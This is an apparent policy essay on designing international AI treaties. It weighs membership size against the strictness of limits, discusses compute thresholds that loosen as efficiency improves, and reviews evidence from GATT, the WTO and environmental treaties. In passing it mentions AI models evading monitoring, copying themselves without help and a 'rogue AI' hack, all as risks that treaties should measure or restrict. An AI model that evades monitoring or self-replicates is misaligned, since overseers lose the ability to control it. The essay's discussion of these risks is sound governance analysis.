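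Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, accept much of this logic but reject its description of treaties. They concede that in their own model, too, a leading state could bring every country in if it could set a separate quota for each. But they consider this unrealistic, because international agreements almost always use general rules, such as equal percentage cuts. Even the Kyoto quotas came partly out of arguments about general rules, including different base years for post-Communist countries and credits for forests. The two sides are partly describing the same treaties differently, since the different levels Gilligan observes were often, according to Stone and his co-authors, produced by one formula.

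In Stone and colleagues' model, every member makes the same effort towards a shared benefit, but a larger state's effort achieves more. A small state bears the same burden as any other member, but its own contribution makes little difference to the benefit it receives, so small states drop out first as the leading state asks for more. Even so, a uniform rule does not always produce a trade-off between a larger coalition and greater effort. They kept the combined size of five potential members constant and varied how it was distributed. In one case, every enlargement of the coalition lowered the level of effort that was best for the leading state to demand. In another, enlarging the coalition's combined size from 0.85 to 1.60 raised that level from 2.88 to 12.34, but adding a very small state, which increased the size from 2.02 to 2.04, lowered it from 14.98 to 13.89. In the third case, every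 enlargement raised it.

Tailored duties are also harder to negotiate than in Gilligan's model, where the first proposal always succeeds. In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) had 212 people negotiate in groups of four over contributions to a common project that benefited some of them more than others. Some groups had to agree unanimously on a separate contribution for each participant. Others negotiated a single minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became the minimum for everyone. When commitments were enforceable, they averaged 73 per cent of the best possible level with the uniform minimum and 33 per cent with tailored contributions.

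This result is striking because the uniform design lets the least ambitious participant set everyone's contribution, which is supposed to ruin negotiations. But whoever made the lowest proposal could also raise everyone's contribution by proposing more, so most people proposed high numbers. The tailored talks mostly failed because people could not agree on how much each should contribute. Only 43 per cent ended in an agreement, although those that did reached 87 per cent of the best level. The experiment suggests that a common limit works well when all the parties would gain from a strict one. It does not show what happens when a party would lose from a strict limit, as a developer state might believe it would, and it did not test adding a fifth negotiator.

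Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, suggest combining the two approaches. If every member gets the same deal, its terms have to be generous enough for the member with the highest costs, so everyone else gets more than they needed. Separate deals avoid that waste but take more negotiating, since 100 countries make 4,950 pairs. They therefore expect many regimes to have a uniform and rather shallow core, offer special terms to members with high costs, and exclude states with even higher costs. In an AI treaty, the members with the highest costs would probably be the developer states, which the others cannot sensibly exclude. This reasoning suggests one basic text for everyone, with special terms for the United States and China.

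### Common and differentiated AI limits

Proposals for AI limits include both common limits and duties that differ by state. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, is an appeal for common limits. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) describes it as a call for a binding agreement that would categorically prohibit anyone from building or using AI systems for certain purposes. Because these prohibitions would apply everywhere, the trade-off can return. If one state drafting the agreement insists on a narrower definition of a forbidden system, the definition becomes narrower for every state.

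*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead proposes that responsibility should vary with a country's level of development, technical capacity and existing institutions. The leading developers would be responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, and the parties affected by those models would keep a right to supervise. Under such a plan, a hesitant state that doesn't develop frontier models would have no frontier duties of its own for negotiators to weaken. It could still weaken the text by objecting to other states' duties, for instance because it feared slower access to new models, but it could not argue that those duties would burden its own companies.

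A duty can have the same wording for all states but affect them differently in practice if it applies only to those hosting frontier training. "Any state in which a company trains a model above this level must inspect the training" is a general rule, of the kind that Stone and colleagues consider normal. It would require substantial work from two or three governments and nothing yet from most of the others. The states with this duty would not quite match the developer states, because a country with no AI company of its own could host a foreign company's data centres. That country would then have to inspect the training and would have a reason to want the duty loosened.

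### States with nothing to cut

Gilligan's result is about adding states that have something to reduce. The fifth state in his example is valuable because it is the worst polluter, so its counterpart in AI would be a developer state. Few people doubt that a treaty is better with the United States in it, but it is unclear what happens when countries like Norway and Niger join. They do no frontier training, so they have no reduction of their own to offer in exchange for another state's.

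If state 5's ideal level is changed from 2 to 0, his formulas, with the missing 1 restored, give total pollution of 1.00 whether or not state 5 belongs to the treaty, as long as one of the other states makes the proposal. State 5 has no cut to offer and would gladly accept, so its membership gives the proposer no slack to use for deeper cuts. But its membership doesn't weaken the treaty either, as the pessimistic view of large negotiations would predict it does.

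The total does fall, to about 0.49, if state 5 is randomly chosen as the proposer. State 5 has no pollution of its own, so it uses all of its advantage as proposer to reduce the other states' pollution. This case is extreme, and it assumes that the polluters prefer a harsh treaty to another round of delay, which developer states might not. Still, it suggests that a non-developer state can gain more by helping to draft the text than by signing it.

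Such states may also have other things to trade. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) studies places that host no frontier developer. They cannot regulate how companies create frontier models, but their markets, regional influence or regulations give them some power over how companies deploy them. The paper counts France and Canada as borderline cases because France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, though with less computing power than frontier models require. A state with a large market can offer access to it in return for restraint, and one that makes essential equipment for AI chips could offer to control its export. Niger has no such market or equipment to offer, and most UN members are closer to its position than to France's.

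A non-developer state can also promise never to start frontier training. The promise is useful if the country could plausibly start within the life of the treaty, as France perhaps could. Most countries could not, so their promise would have no effect. In existing proposals, the incentives mostly go to non-developer states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes sharing AI resources and technology as a way to attract states that are not at the frontier. Developer states would want to know what they would get in return.

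### A ban on one kind of system

The case for a common limit is strongest when one violation could defeat its purpose. In Gilligan's model, a cut by one state makes up for pollution by another, so a lenient level for the reluctant state does little damage. But if one country is allowed to build a system that could cause a worldwide catastrophe, the restraint of all the others gives them little protection.

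*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty against AI far more capable than people. Its members would limit the size of training runs, measured in total operations, and restrict research into better algorithms. Suppose most states would forbid training above 10^26 operations, but one developer state will accept nothing stricter than 10^28. Giving that state a separate limit would solve the negotiating problem in the way Gilligan recommends. But the stricter limit would then apply only in countries where hardly anyone trains on that scale, so the treaty would be nearly useless.

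A ban can therefore bring back the full trade-off, but non-developer states don't necessarily cause it. A newcomer would loosen this ban only if it were even more reluctant than the developer state at 10^28, perhaps because it hoped to build or host such a system.

Governments could still vary the duties that support the ban. Under the same proposal, members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Countries with large numbers of chips would do most of this work, and countries with hardly any could have a light reporting duty. A reluctant government might also get money, technology or extra time to set up inspections. Time is the most dangerous of these concessions, because a country with a long enough exemption from the ban itself could finish the system before the ban applied.

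### A licence above a capability level

An agreement could bar companies from training a model above a stated level of capability without a licence from the government of the country where they train it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of international meetings on AI safety, says developers should have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross red lines. A licence could require this. The work of licensing would fall on governments that host frontier training, and other governments would have no licences to issue.

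A treaty may give states different duties but still set one capability level for all of them. Suppose two host states would require a licence once a model can help a science graduate make a biological weapon. A newcomer that worries about delays in getting new models insists on waiting until a model can replace a leading specialist. If the treaty sets a single level that everyone must approve, the host states end up with the looser one, even though the newcomer will never license anything. If each host state commits to its own level, the newcomer's objection doesn't have this effect. Who must approve the level therefore matters more here than how many states sign the treaty.

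Separate levels create a different problem, because companies can move their training between countries. Gilligan suggests that the European Union's partial shift from harmonised rules to mutual recognition, under which members accept one another's standards, may have been a way around the trade-off as membership grew. If AI licences worked like that, a company could train in the country with the lowest standard and sell its model in all the others. The loosest licence would then become close to a common limit, even though no one had negotiated it. Adding a country with lax standards could therefore loosen the whole system, but only if that country had data centres large enough for frontier training.

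Importing countries could resist this by refusing models with inadequate licences. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposed international organisation that would certify whether states comply with agreed standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would give states that don't develop AI a duty that mattered, since they control access to their customers. It is less certain how much the restriction would change the models themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out that a company can sell an identical model in every market and vary only the accompanying documents, such as risk assessments. A strict importer might get better paperwork for a model already trained to the looser standard, so the trade restriction would have to depend on what the company did before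 and during training.

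## What happens if talks fail, and why agreed limits are hard to change

Underdal's law applies when failed talks leave each government to decide for itself. Once a common rule exists, failed talks usually leave that rule in force. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the most enthusiastic party then decides the outcome, rather than the least enthusiastic one, because a single veto is enough to keep the rule.

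Suppose the two developer states whose maximums were 3 and 5 have agreed on a limit of 3. If a new government in the more reluctant state prefers 1, it needs the other state's consent to loosen the limit and probably won't get it. A newcomer with a maximum of 1 would have lowered the ceiling to 1 if it had joined the original talks, but now it can only accept 3 or stay out. Under consensus, then, it is safer to admit reluctant states after setting a limit than before.

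### Rules that outlive their majorities

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) bans commercial trade in the species on its strictest list. Adding a species to the list takes two-thirds of the votes, and so does removing one. If 180 countries vote, 120 must support a ban for it to pass, but 61 can then block its removal.

The sanctions the Security Council imposed on Iraq after the 1990 invasion of Kuwait worked in a similar way. A Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Any permanent member could therefore have blocked the sanctions at the start, and could later block a decision to lift them. Most of the sanctions lasted until 2003.

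Hovi and Sprinz's third example comes from the European Union, whose members met in 1996 and 1997 to revise its treaties. The European Court of Justice had made it easier for people to enforce European law against their own governments. A group led by the United Kingdom wanted to make governments liable only for grave and manifest breaches, to spell out the Court's power to limit the backdated effect of its judgments, and to give national time limits more scope. These proposals were the least ambitious programme, but they failed because treaty changes required unanimity, which gave every member a veto. The same rule would have allowed the British government to block any treaty change that gave the Court more power.

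A large membership makes this protection stronger. The 86 per cent chance that at least one of 193 states would object to adopting an AI limit applies equally to repealing one. Although strict non-developer states can't secure a stricter limit under consensus, they can block the repeal of one already agreed.

### The default for a first AI limit

No binding international limit on frontier AI exists yet, so if talks fail, national laws and company policies continue to apply. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws fall far short of a cap on training. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's governor vetoed an earlier bill before signing this narrower law,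 which did not cover a later hack involving OpenAI.

Companies may restrain themselves further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed "common limits" that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and offered to work on shared measures. But a company can usually abandon a voluntary promise more easily than a country can leave a treaty.

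A developer state that dislikes binding limits can live with this default, and can prolong it by drawing out the talks. A non-developer state that wants a strict limit loses more with each year of delay, because companies keep training more capable models and its own laws cannot reach training abroad. The developer state has little reason to hurry unless something changes its mind, such as a serious accident or a rival's sudden progress.

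Hurrying is also risky. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. Entrenchment is a greater danger in a treaty run by consensus than in a national parliament, because one member satisfied with a bad rule can block its repeal, while a parliament can repeal a bad law by majority vote.

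### How a computing limit ages

A fixed computing limit loosens as fast as algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that rate. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale, and then fitted this relationship:

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 by comparing Llama models of different sizes built the same way. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The number of operations needed for the same capability could therefore fall each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

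At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The table also shows two other estimates. Scher and Thiergart (2025) cite a slower rate of threefold a year in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Ho and colleagues found a ninefold rate when they looked only at the models with the best algorithms of their time.

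| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

At sixfold a year, a fixed limit becomes ten times looser in about 15 months. If a reluctant newcomer insisted on raising the threshold from 10^27 to 10^28, that would loosen it by the same amount, but everyone would notice the change.

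The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' results ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year, depending on which family of Llama models they used to measure k. They also assumed the same rate for small and large training runs because they lacked the data to test whether the rates differ.

A fixed limit can also cover more and more models, even as it misses capabilities that it used to catch. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that more models could cross that law's threshold of 10^26 operations as computing improves and investment grows.

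Recent models suggest that the loosening is already a practical problem. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations. A treaty that copied California's threshold today would not cover most of the year's models from one of the leading companies. In an online discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing power. A reply pointed out that the strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" of them.

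### Ways to revise the number

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold regularly, but under consensus any member can block each revision. With the same 1 per cent chance of an objection from each of 193 members, a yearly update would pass only about 14 per cent of the time, or once every seven years on average. The limit would loosen in the meantime, even if no member ever asked for a looser one. Adding members can therefore weaken a limit even when no newcomer is especially reluctant, an effect that Underdal's law doesn't cover.

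The Montreal Protocol, on substances that damage the ozone layer, lets members speed up cuts in the substances it already controls without a new round of ratification. Members first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member.

In an AI treaty with the same rule, non-developer states would have most of the votes and could tighten the limit over a developer state's objection. The developer states would foresee this and probably ask for a separate majority of their own, as the two groups of countries have under the Montreal Protocol. But if there are only two developer states, a majority would require both, so each could again veto a tighter limit.

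Another option is to give the job to a technical body. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update the law's definition of a frontier model, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department is to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. But the legislature must still act on the advice. An international body with the same powers would send its recommendation back to the members, who would again need consensus.

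A body that could change the number on its own would be faster, but states might not join. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments may disagree with an expert council about which risks matter most and how cautious to be, and would see its authority as a loss of sovereignty. A compromise would be to let the body's number take effect unless the members agree to reject it. The World Trade Organization has a similar rule for rulings in trade disputes, which its members adopt unless they all agree not to.

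Negotiators could also write expected efficiency gains into the treaty, for instance by dividing the threshold by six every year, so that no one would have to approve each step. But the schedule would depend on a very uncertain estimate. After three years, the limit would be eight times stricter than intended if efficiency had actually improved threefold a year, and more than three times looser if it had improved ninefold. Correcting the schedule would then need everyone's consent, and some members would prefer to keep the mistaken limits.

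A lower threshold would also require more inspection. Scher and Thiergart note that, as training becomes more efficient, inspectors must monitor more computing power to detect the training of equally capable models, unless they monitored a great deal from the start. Countries could instead restrict research into better algorithms, as the proposed treaty against superintelligence would, so that the threshold goes out of date more slowly. Such a restriction is probably harder to verify than a cap on computing power, since much of the research is ordinary intellectual work.

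### Limits that do not depend on computing power

A limit defined by capability would not become outdated in this way, because it would apply to a dangerous ability however few operations the training took. Finke's examples include a system that can copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks at a given level. But nobody yet has a definition that would hold up against companies with a strong reason to get around it, and governments might disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

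Pachocki's proposal partly relies on a different measure, pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. More efficient pretraining would not loosen such a limit, because the loss reflects what the model has learned rather than how many operations it took. Improvements in reinforcement learning would still loosen it. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining alone could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

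Anthropic instead proposes to combine tests of finished models with evidence on how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. The proposal would also give independent evaluators access to the companies' internal work. This approach seems to reflect the danger better than any single number, but it requires more judgement, and each judgement gives a reluctant state in a consensus body something else to dispute.

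### Expiry dates and conditions for relaxing a limit

A government might accept a strict limit for five years that it would refuse to accept permanently. If reluctant states expect to be unable to loosen a limit later, they may therefore insist on a weaker one in the first agreement. An expiry date reduces that fear. But if states can't agree on a replacement when the treaty expires, each is again free to decide for itself, so the least ambitious state again determines how strict a shared limit can be.

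Finke considers when the members of an AI treaty should relax it, assuming that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent. But the date would not depend on whether AI had become safe to develop, companies could prepare for the day the cap ends, and lobbyists would know exactly when to push for its end.

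The alternatives try to tie any loosening of the cap to the risk itself. Finke rates progress in preparedness, including safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, as the most accurate condition, though it is harder to verify and has little precedent. A period without AI accidents would be easier to verify, but it would be weak evidence about the more powerful systems that the treaty had prevented, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. Members could also wait until they had created a joint international AI project, but if the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the cap in force by refusing.

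Finke recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could agree to extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This is a sensible way to postpone a question that nobody can answer yet, but because the treaty expires by default, a member that wanted the cap to end would only have to reject both the conditions and the extension. Renewing the treaty automatically unless all the members agreed to end it would protect the cap much better, but would presumably attract fewer signatures.

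The cap would also need updating long before the fifth year. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, a cap left unchanged for five years would permit capabilities that would have needed about 7,800 times as many operations at the start. Progress might be slower under a treaty, because companies could not test new methods in larger training runs, but Finke too expects AI to keep improving under a cap.

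### Leaving the agreement

A veto protects a limit only while the members stay in the agreement. Hovi and Sprinz accept that the existing rule is the true default only when leaving is impractical, and note that leaving an environmental treaty may harm a state less than leaving the European Union. But states can leave even the Union. The United Kingdom tried and failed to restrict the Court of Justice in 1997, and left in 2020. One of its government's stated aims was to escape the Court's jurisdiction.

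Finke's review of major arms and environmental treaties suggests that states rarely leave, but that those that do include very powerful ones. No state has withdrawn from the ozone agreements or the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice moved to leave the Paris climate agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members do not recognise the withdrawal. More recently, several European states have left the landmine treaty.

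Negotiators could try to prevent this by leaving out a withdrawal clause. International law generally does not allow a state to leave a treaty that has no such clause, unless the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. But a government that feels trapped may cheat instead, and others may never join if they expect to be trapped. Finke would allow withdrawal after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The main worry is that a country outside the treaty could catch up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If no outsider could plausibly build frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out.

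The right to leave an AI treaty gives some members far more bargaining power than others. If a small non-developer state threatened to leave unless the limit was loosened, the other members could let it leave. If the United States or China made that threat, the other members would have to choose between a looser limit and probably no agreement. Lock-in is therefore weakest against the states whose companies the limit is meant to restrain. A longer notice period would help, because a departing developer state would remain bound while the others prepared a response. But it would also bind the remaining members for longer if an outsider started to overtake them.

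## Statistical evidence on membership and depth

Researchers have looked for a link between membership and depth in hundreds of agreements, and their results seem to conflict. This is partly because they have asked three different questions: whether deep treaties attract fewer members, whether agreements founded by many states are shallower, and whether an organisation becomes weaker as it grows. Procedural loosening happens during negotiations, so data on who ratified the finished text are only indirect evidence about it.

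### Do deep treaties attract fewer members?

Bernauer and colleagues examined 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that any country could join, and counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006. The totals ran from 1 to 180. They noted from the texts which features each treaty contained, such as quantified targets, monitoring or financial help, rather than giving it a single score for depth. They estimated how each feature changed the number of ratifications, holding the others constant and allowing for the extra time older treaties had to attract members.

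| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, quantified obligations | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| A secretariat of its own | −34% | Yes |
| Concerns a global public good | −45% | Yes |

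An effect is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. By that test, precise targets discouraged some countries from ratifying, but monitoring and enforcement did not. The effects multiply, so a treaty with precise targets and assistance for developing countries would be expected to get about 0.70 × 7.48, or 5.2, times as many ratifications as a treaty with neither. Bernauer and his co-authors conclude that negotiators don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members.

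The figure of 648 per cent is too high to take literally. The authors acknowledge that negotiators are most likely to offer assistance when a problem cannot be solved without developing countries, and many developing countries would join those treaties anyway. The result for monitoring may not apply to AI. The authors could not rule out that most monitoring and enforcement provisions in environmental treaties are not applied in practice, in which case governments had no reason to fear them. Inspectors with a right to enter private data centres would probably worry governments more.

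Their measure of obligations also captures precision better than strictness. A treaty counted as having specific obligations if it set numerical goals, whether or not they were demanding. An AI treaty with a threshold of 10^30 training operations would therefore score the same as one with a threshold of 10^24.

A more basic problem is that negotiators may weaken a text before anyone ratifies it. If they softened the hardest treaties in advance to attract members, the ratification figures would leave out much of the deterrent effect of depth. Bernauer and his co-authors reply that if treaties had already been adjusted to suit everyone, they would all have attracted similar numbers of members, and they did not. They also found much the same effects among rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies. This evidence shows that negotiators do not tailor treaties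 perfectly, but they could still have tailored them a good deal. The researchers accept that they probably underestimate how far specific obligations deter countries.

In a further test covering 211 treaties, those whose main body decided by unanimity attracted no more ratifications than the others, even though unanimity gives each government a veto over decisions it dislikes. Negotiators of an AI treaty might therefore not need to offer every country a veto to get a large membership. But the United States and China may well value a veto more than the average country does, and the average result is weak evidence about two states.

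More recent work has studied treaties that give different countries different duties. In *Differentiation in Environmental Treaty Making*, Barros Leal Farias and Roger (2023) built a new measure of the special treatment that environmental treaties give developing countries. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, which covers 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015, cites them among researchers who dispute that strict obligations keep states away. It also finds that agreements with such special treatment gained more members after they entered into force. Both the models and the data therefore suggest that varying the duties helps, as Gilligan argued.

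### Are agreements founded by many states shallower?

Studies that compare agreements at their founding give mixed answers. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) used a random sample of agreements from several fields and found that those with more members tended to have more demanding written terms. This was a side result of a study on how long negotiations take. Agreements with no expiry date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones, which fits the idea that governments bargain harder over rules they expect to last longer.

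Slapin and Gray (2014), in *Depth, ambition and width in regional economic organizations*, asked experts to rate how deeply members of such organisations cooperate, and found no relationship between those ratings and the number of members.

In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov (2021) tested 234 trade agreements and found that larger groups of states made shallower agreements, but only when the agreement was the group's first. They found no such pattern in follow-up agreements or in deals between a regional bloc and an outside party. They argue that a large group starts out with very different preferences, and that a first agreement teaches its members enough to cooperate more deeply the next time. A bloc settles its differences internally, so its talks with an outsider resemble talks between two countries.

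If the same pattern holds for AI, a large membership is most likely to weaken the first international limit, and Underdal's law also applies at that stage. The result for follow-up agreements is less reassuring because groups that quarrelled over their first agreement may never have negotiated a second, so the sample probably overrepresents groups that got on.

Failed negotiations cause a similar problem for all these comparisons, because they leave no agreement to measure. Suppose ten groups of five states and ten groups of a hundred states each try to write an equally strict treaty. All the small groups succeed, but only three of the large ones do. Anyone who compares the thirteen finished treaties will find no link between size and strictness, even though seven of the large groups failed. Governments also choose whom to invite. If they open talks to everyone mainly when the subject is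 uncontroversial, large agreements will look deeper than they would if the same states had joined a difficult negotiation.

### Does an organisation weaken as it grows?

Following one organisation over time avoids some of these problems, since its aims stay roughly the same while its membership changes. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) did this in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its 1995 successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). They also measured depth by how much extra trade membership created, rather than by what members had promised.

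To estimate that extra trade, they used a gravity model, the standard statistical model of trade between pairs of countries. Their main version covered 681,086 observations from 1948 to 2012, each of them one country's imports from another in one year. It controlled for lasting features of each pair, such as distance and a shared language, and for each country's circumstances in each year, such as the size of its economy. In simplified form:

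ln(imports) = a × M + b × M × ln(N) + controls

M is 1 if both countries are members and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of members. The effect of membership on trade is therefore a + b × ln(N). If b is negative, this effect falls as the organisation grows.

For GATT, a was 0.33 and b was −0.06. With the ten countries that were members for most of 1948, the effect is 0.33 − 0.06 × 2.3, or about 0.19, which is roughly 21 per cent more trade. With 60 members, a size GATT reached around 1964, the effect falls to about 0.08, or 9 per cent, and is no longer statistically significant.

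The WTO's decline was steeper (b = −1.49). Bearce and colleagues estimate its effect at 0.39 in 1995, when it had 98 members, or about 48 per cent more trade. Their published coefficients imply a larger starting effect, of about 0.67. By 2005 the WTO had about 148 members, and its effect was no longer significant.

They repeated the analysis with other methods. In one, they kept pairs of countries that did not trade with each other and used a stricter test of significance. In another, they used different data, counted some countries that took part without being formal members, and controlled for fewer variables.

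| Method | When GATT's effect stops being significant | When the WTO's effect stops being significant |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | About 60 members | About 148 members |
| Stricter model, including pairs with no trade | No positive effect at any size | 125 to 135 members |
| Model with fewer controls | Never, though it shrinks | About 134 members |

The evidence for the WTO is fairly consistent, but the evidence for GATT depends on the method. Even in the main model, the estimate of b for GATT is barely larger than its standard error of 0.05, so GATT may not have weakened at all. The exact membership figures also deserve little weight. An effect can lose statistical significance because it has become small or because the data have become too noisy to detect it, so the sixtieth country's joining may not have changed anything in particular.

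### Consensus as the explanation

Bearce and his co-authors blame the decline largely on consensus. GATT's rules allowed majority votes, but in practice its members decided by consensus, and the WTO continued the practice. As membership grew, it became harder to agree on new rules for agriculture, services and barriers other than tariffs. Governments that had promised to cut tariffs could then protect their industries in ways that the rules did not cover, so their earlier commitments lost some of their effect.

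Consensus also weakened enforcement. When a GATT panel ruled against a country, that country could block the ruling, and panels often wrote cautious reports to avoid this. According to figures the paper cites, the losing side complied fully with only two-fifths of rulings and ignored nearly a third. The WTO's rules removed the losing side's veto, but a single member can still block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 the appeal body had only one of the three judges it needs to hear a case.

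An AI agreement could lose depth in both of these ways. Members might fail to agree on updating a cap as algorithms improve, and a state might block a finding that it broke the rules.

However, the case of the appeal judges does not show that large memberships are the problem. The United States, a founder of GATT and one of the WTO's most powerful members, could have blocked the same appointments in an organisation of ten members. The statistics do not isolate the effect of consensus either, because both organisations used it throughout. A better test would compare them with an organisation that grew as much but decided by majority vote.

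The main exception to the decline is the Uruguay Round, the negotiations from 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO. By then GATT had more than four times as many members as the 23 that negotiated it in 1947, yet they agreed on new rules for services and intellectual property and on stronger dispute settlement. On average, the WTO's estimated effect on trade was twice GATT's, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. Bearce and his co-authors attribute the outcome to pressure from the United States and the European Community, which forced the talks to a close. The next round began in 2001 and collapsed in 2015 without a result.

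A large membership therefore need not prevent a deeper agreement if the most powerful members want one badly enough. In AI negotiations, the most powerful members would be the developer states, the United States and China. If both wanted a strict limit, they could probably press it on the rest in much the same way. Non-developer states that wanted a stricter limit than either of them did would have far less leverage.

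### Later members and changing times

An organisation's average effect on trade can fall even if its original members cooperate as closely as ever. Ten members form 45 pairs, and 60 members form 1,770. Suppose membership still raises trade by 20 per cent within the original pairs, but by only 5 per cent within the newer ones. The average effect falls to 5.4 per cent, although no country has become less cooperative and total trade has grown. The countries that joined GATT later differed from its founders in many ways, so the change in membership could explain some of the measured decline.

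The same arithmetic would make an AI treaty look much shallower if non-developer states joined. If two developer states each halved the computing power they used for frontier training, the average cut among members would be 50 per cent. If a hundred countries with no frontier training then joined, the average would fall to about 1 per cent, but the amount of frontier training in the world would not change. The total reduction is therefore a better measure of the depth of AI limits than the average across members.

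The effects of size and time are hard to separate, because GATT and the WTO both grew in most years. GATT may have dealt with the easiest tariffs first, which would have made later cuts harder to agree even among its founders. In the published version of their study, Bearce and Eldredge allowed the effect of membership to change with the organisation's age as well as its size. The effect still declined with size, and the decline became stronger for GATT and weaker for the WTO but remained statistically significant for both. This makes it less likely that age alone explains the result. However, the WTO grew from 98 members to about 148 in its first ten years, and no statistical method can fully separate age from size when both rose together over so short a period.

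Environmental agreements seem to have fared better as they grew. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* counted the amendments to each agreement and the countries that joined after it took effect, and found that agreements that gained more members also tended to have more amendments. The Montreal Protocol had 19 amendments between 1990 and 2018 and gained 151 members after entering into force. Most amendments made agreements stricter or better run. In a random sample of 183, about nine-tenths clearly or probably improved environmental governance, and 2 per cent weakened protection.

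The same study found that agreements with more founders had more amendments, but that each additional founder made less difference as the group grew. In small groups, one more founder was associated with about 6 per cent more amendments. Its authors suggest that more members bring more concerns to address, but also make agreement harder to reach. The founders' identity seems to have mattered more than their number. Agreements that the United States helped to found had about four times as many amendments as others, though this may be partly because they covered subjects that needed frequent updates.

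These figures give some reason to think that a large AI treaty could update its limits. But the study controls for whether an agreement provides for amendments, not for whether amendments need consensus, so it cannot show that large groups manage frequent updates when consensus is required. Amendments also don't necessarily make an agreement more effective. GATT's rules became more demanding with each round of talks, yet by the main estimate its effect on trade shrank.

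### Benefits that outsiders receive anyway

Because GATT's members could deny tariff cuts to outsiders, a country that wanted guaranteed access to their markets had to join and accept their terms, which tended to become tougher over time. An AI treaty that prevented a catastrophe would protect countries outside it as much as those inside, so countries would have less reason to join. The same problem may explain why treaties on global public goods attracted 45 per cent fewer ratifications in Bernauer's data than treaties on national ones.

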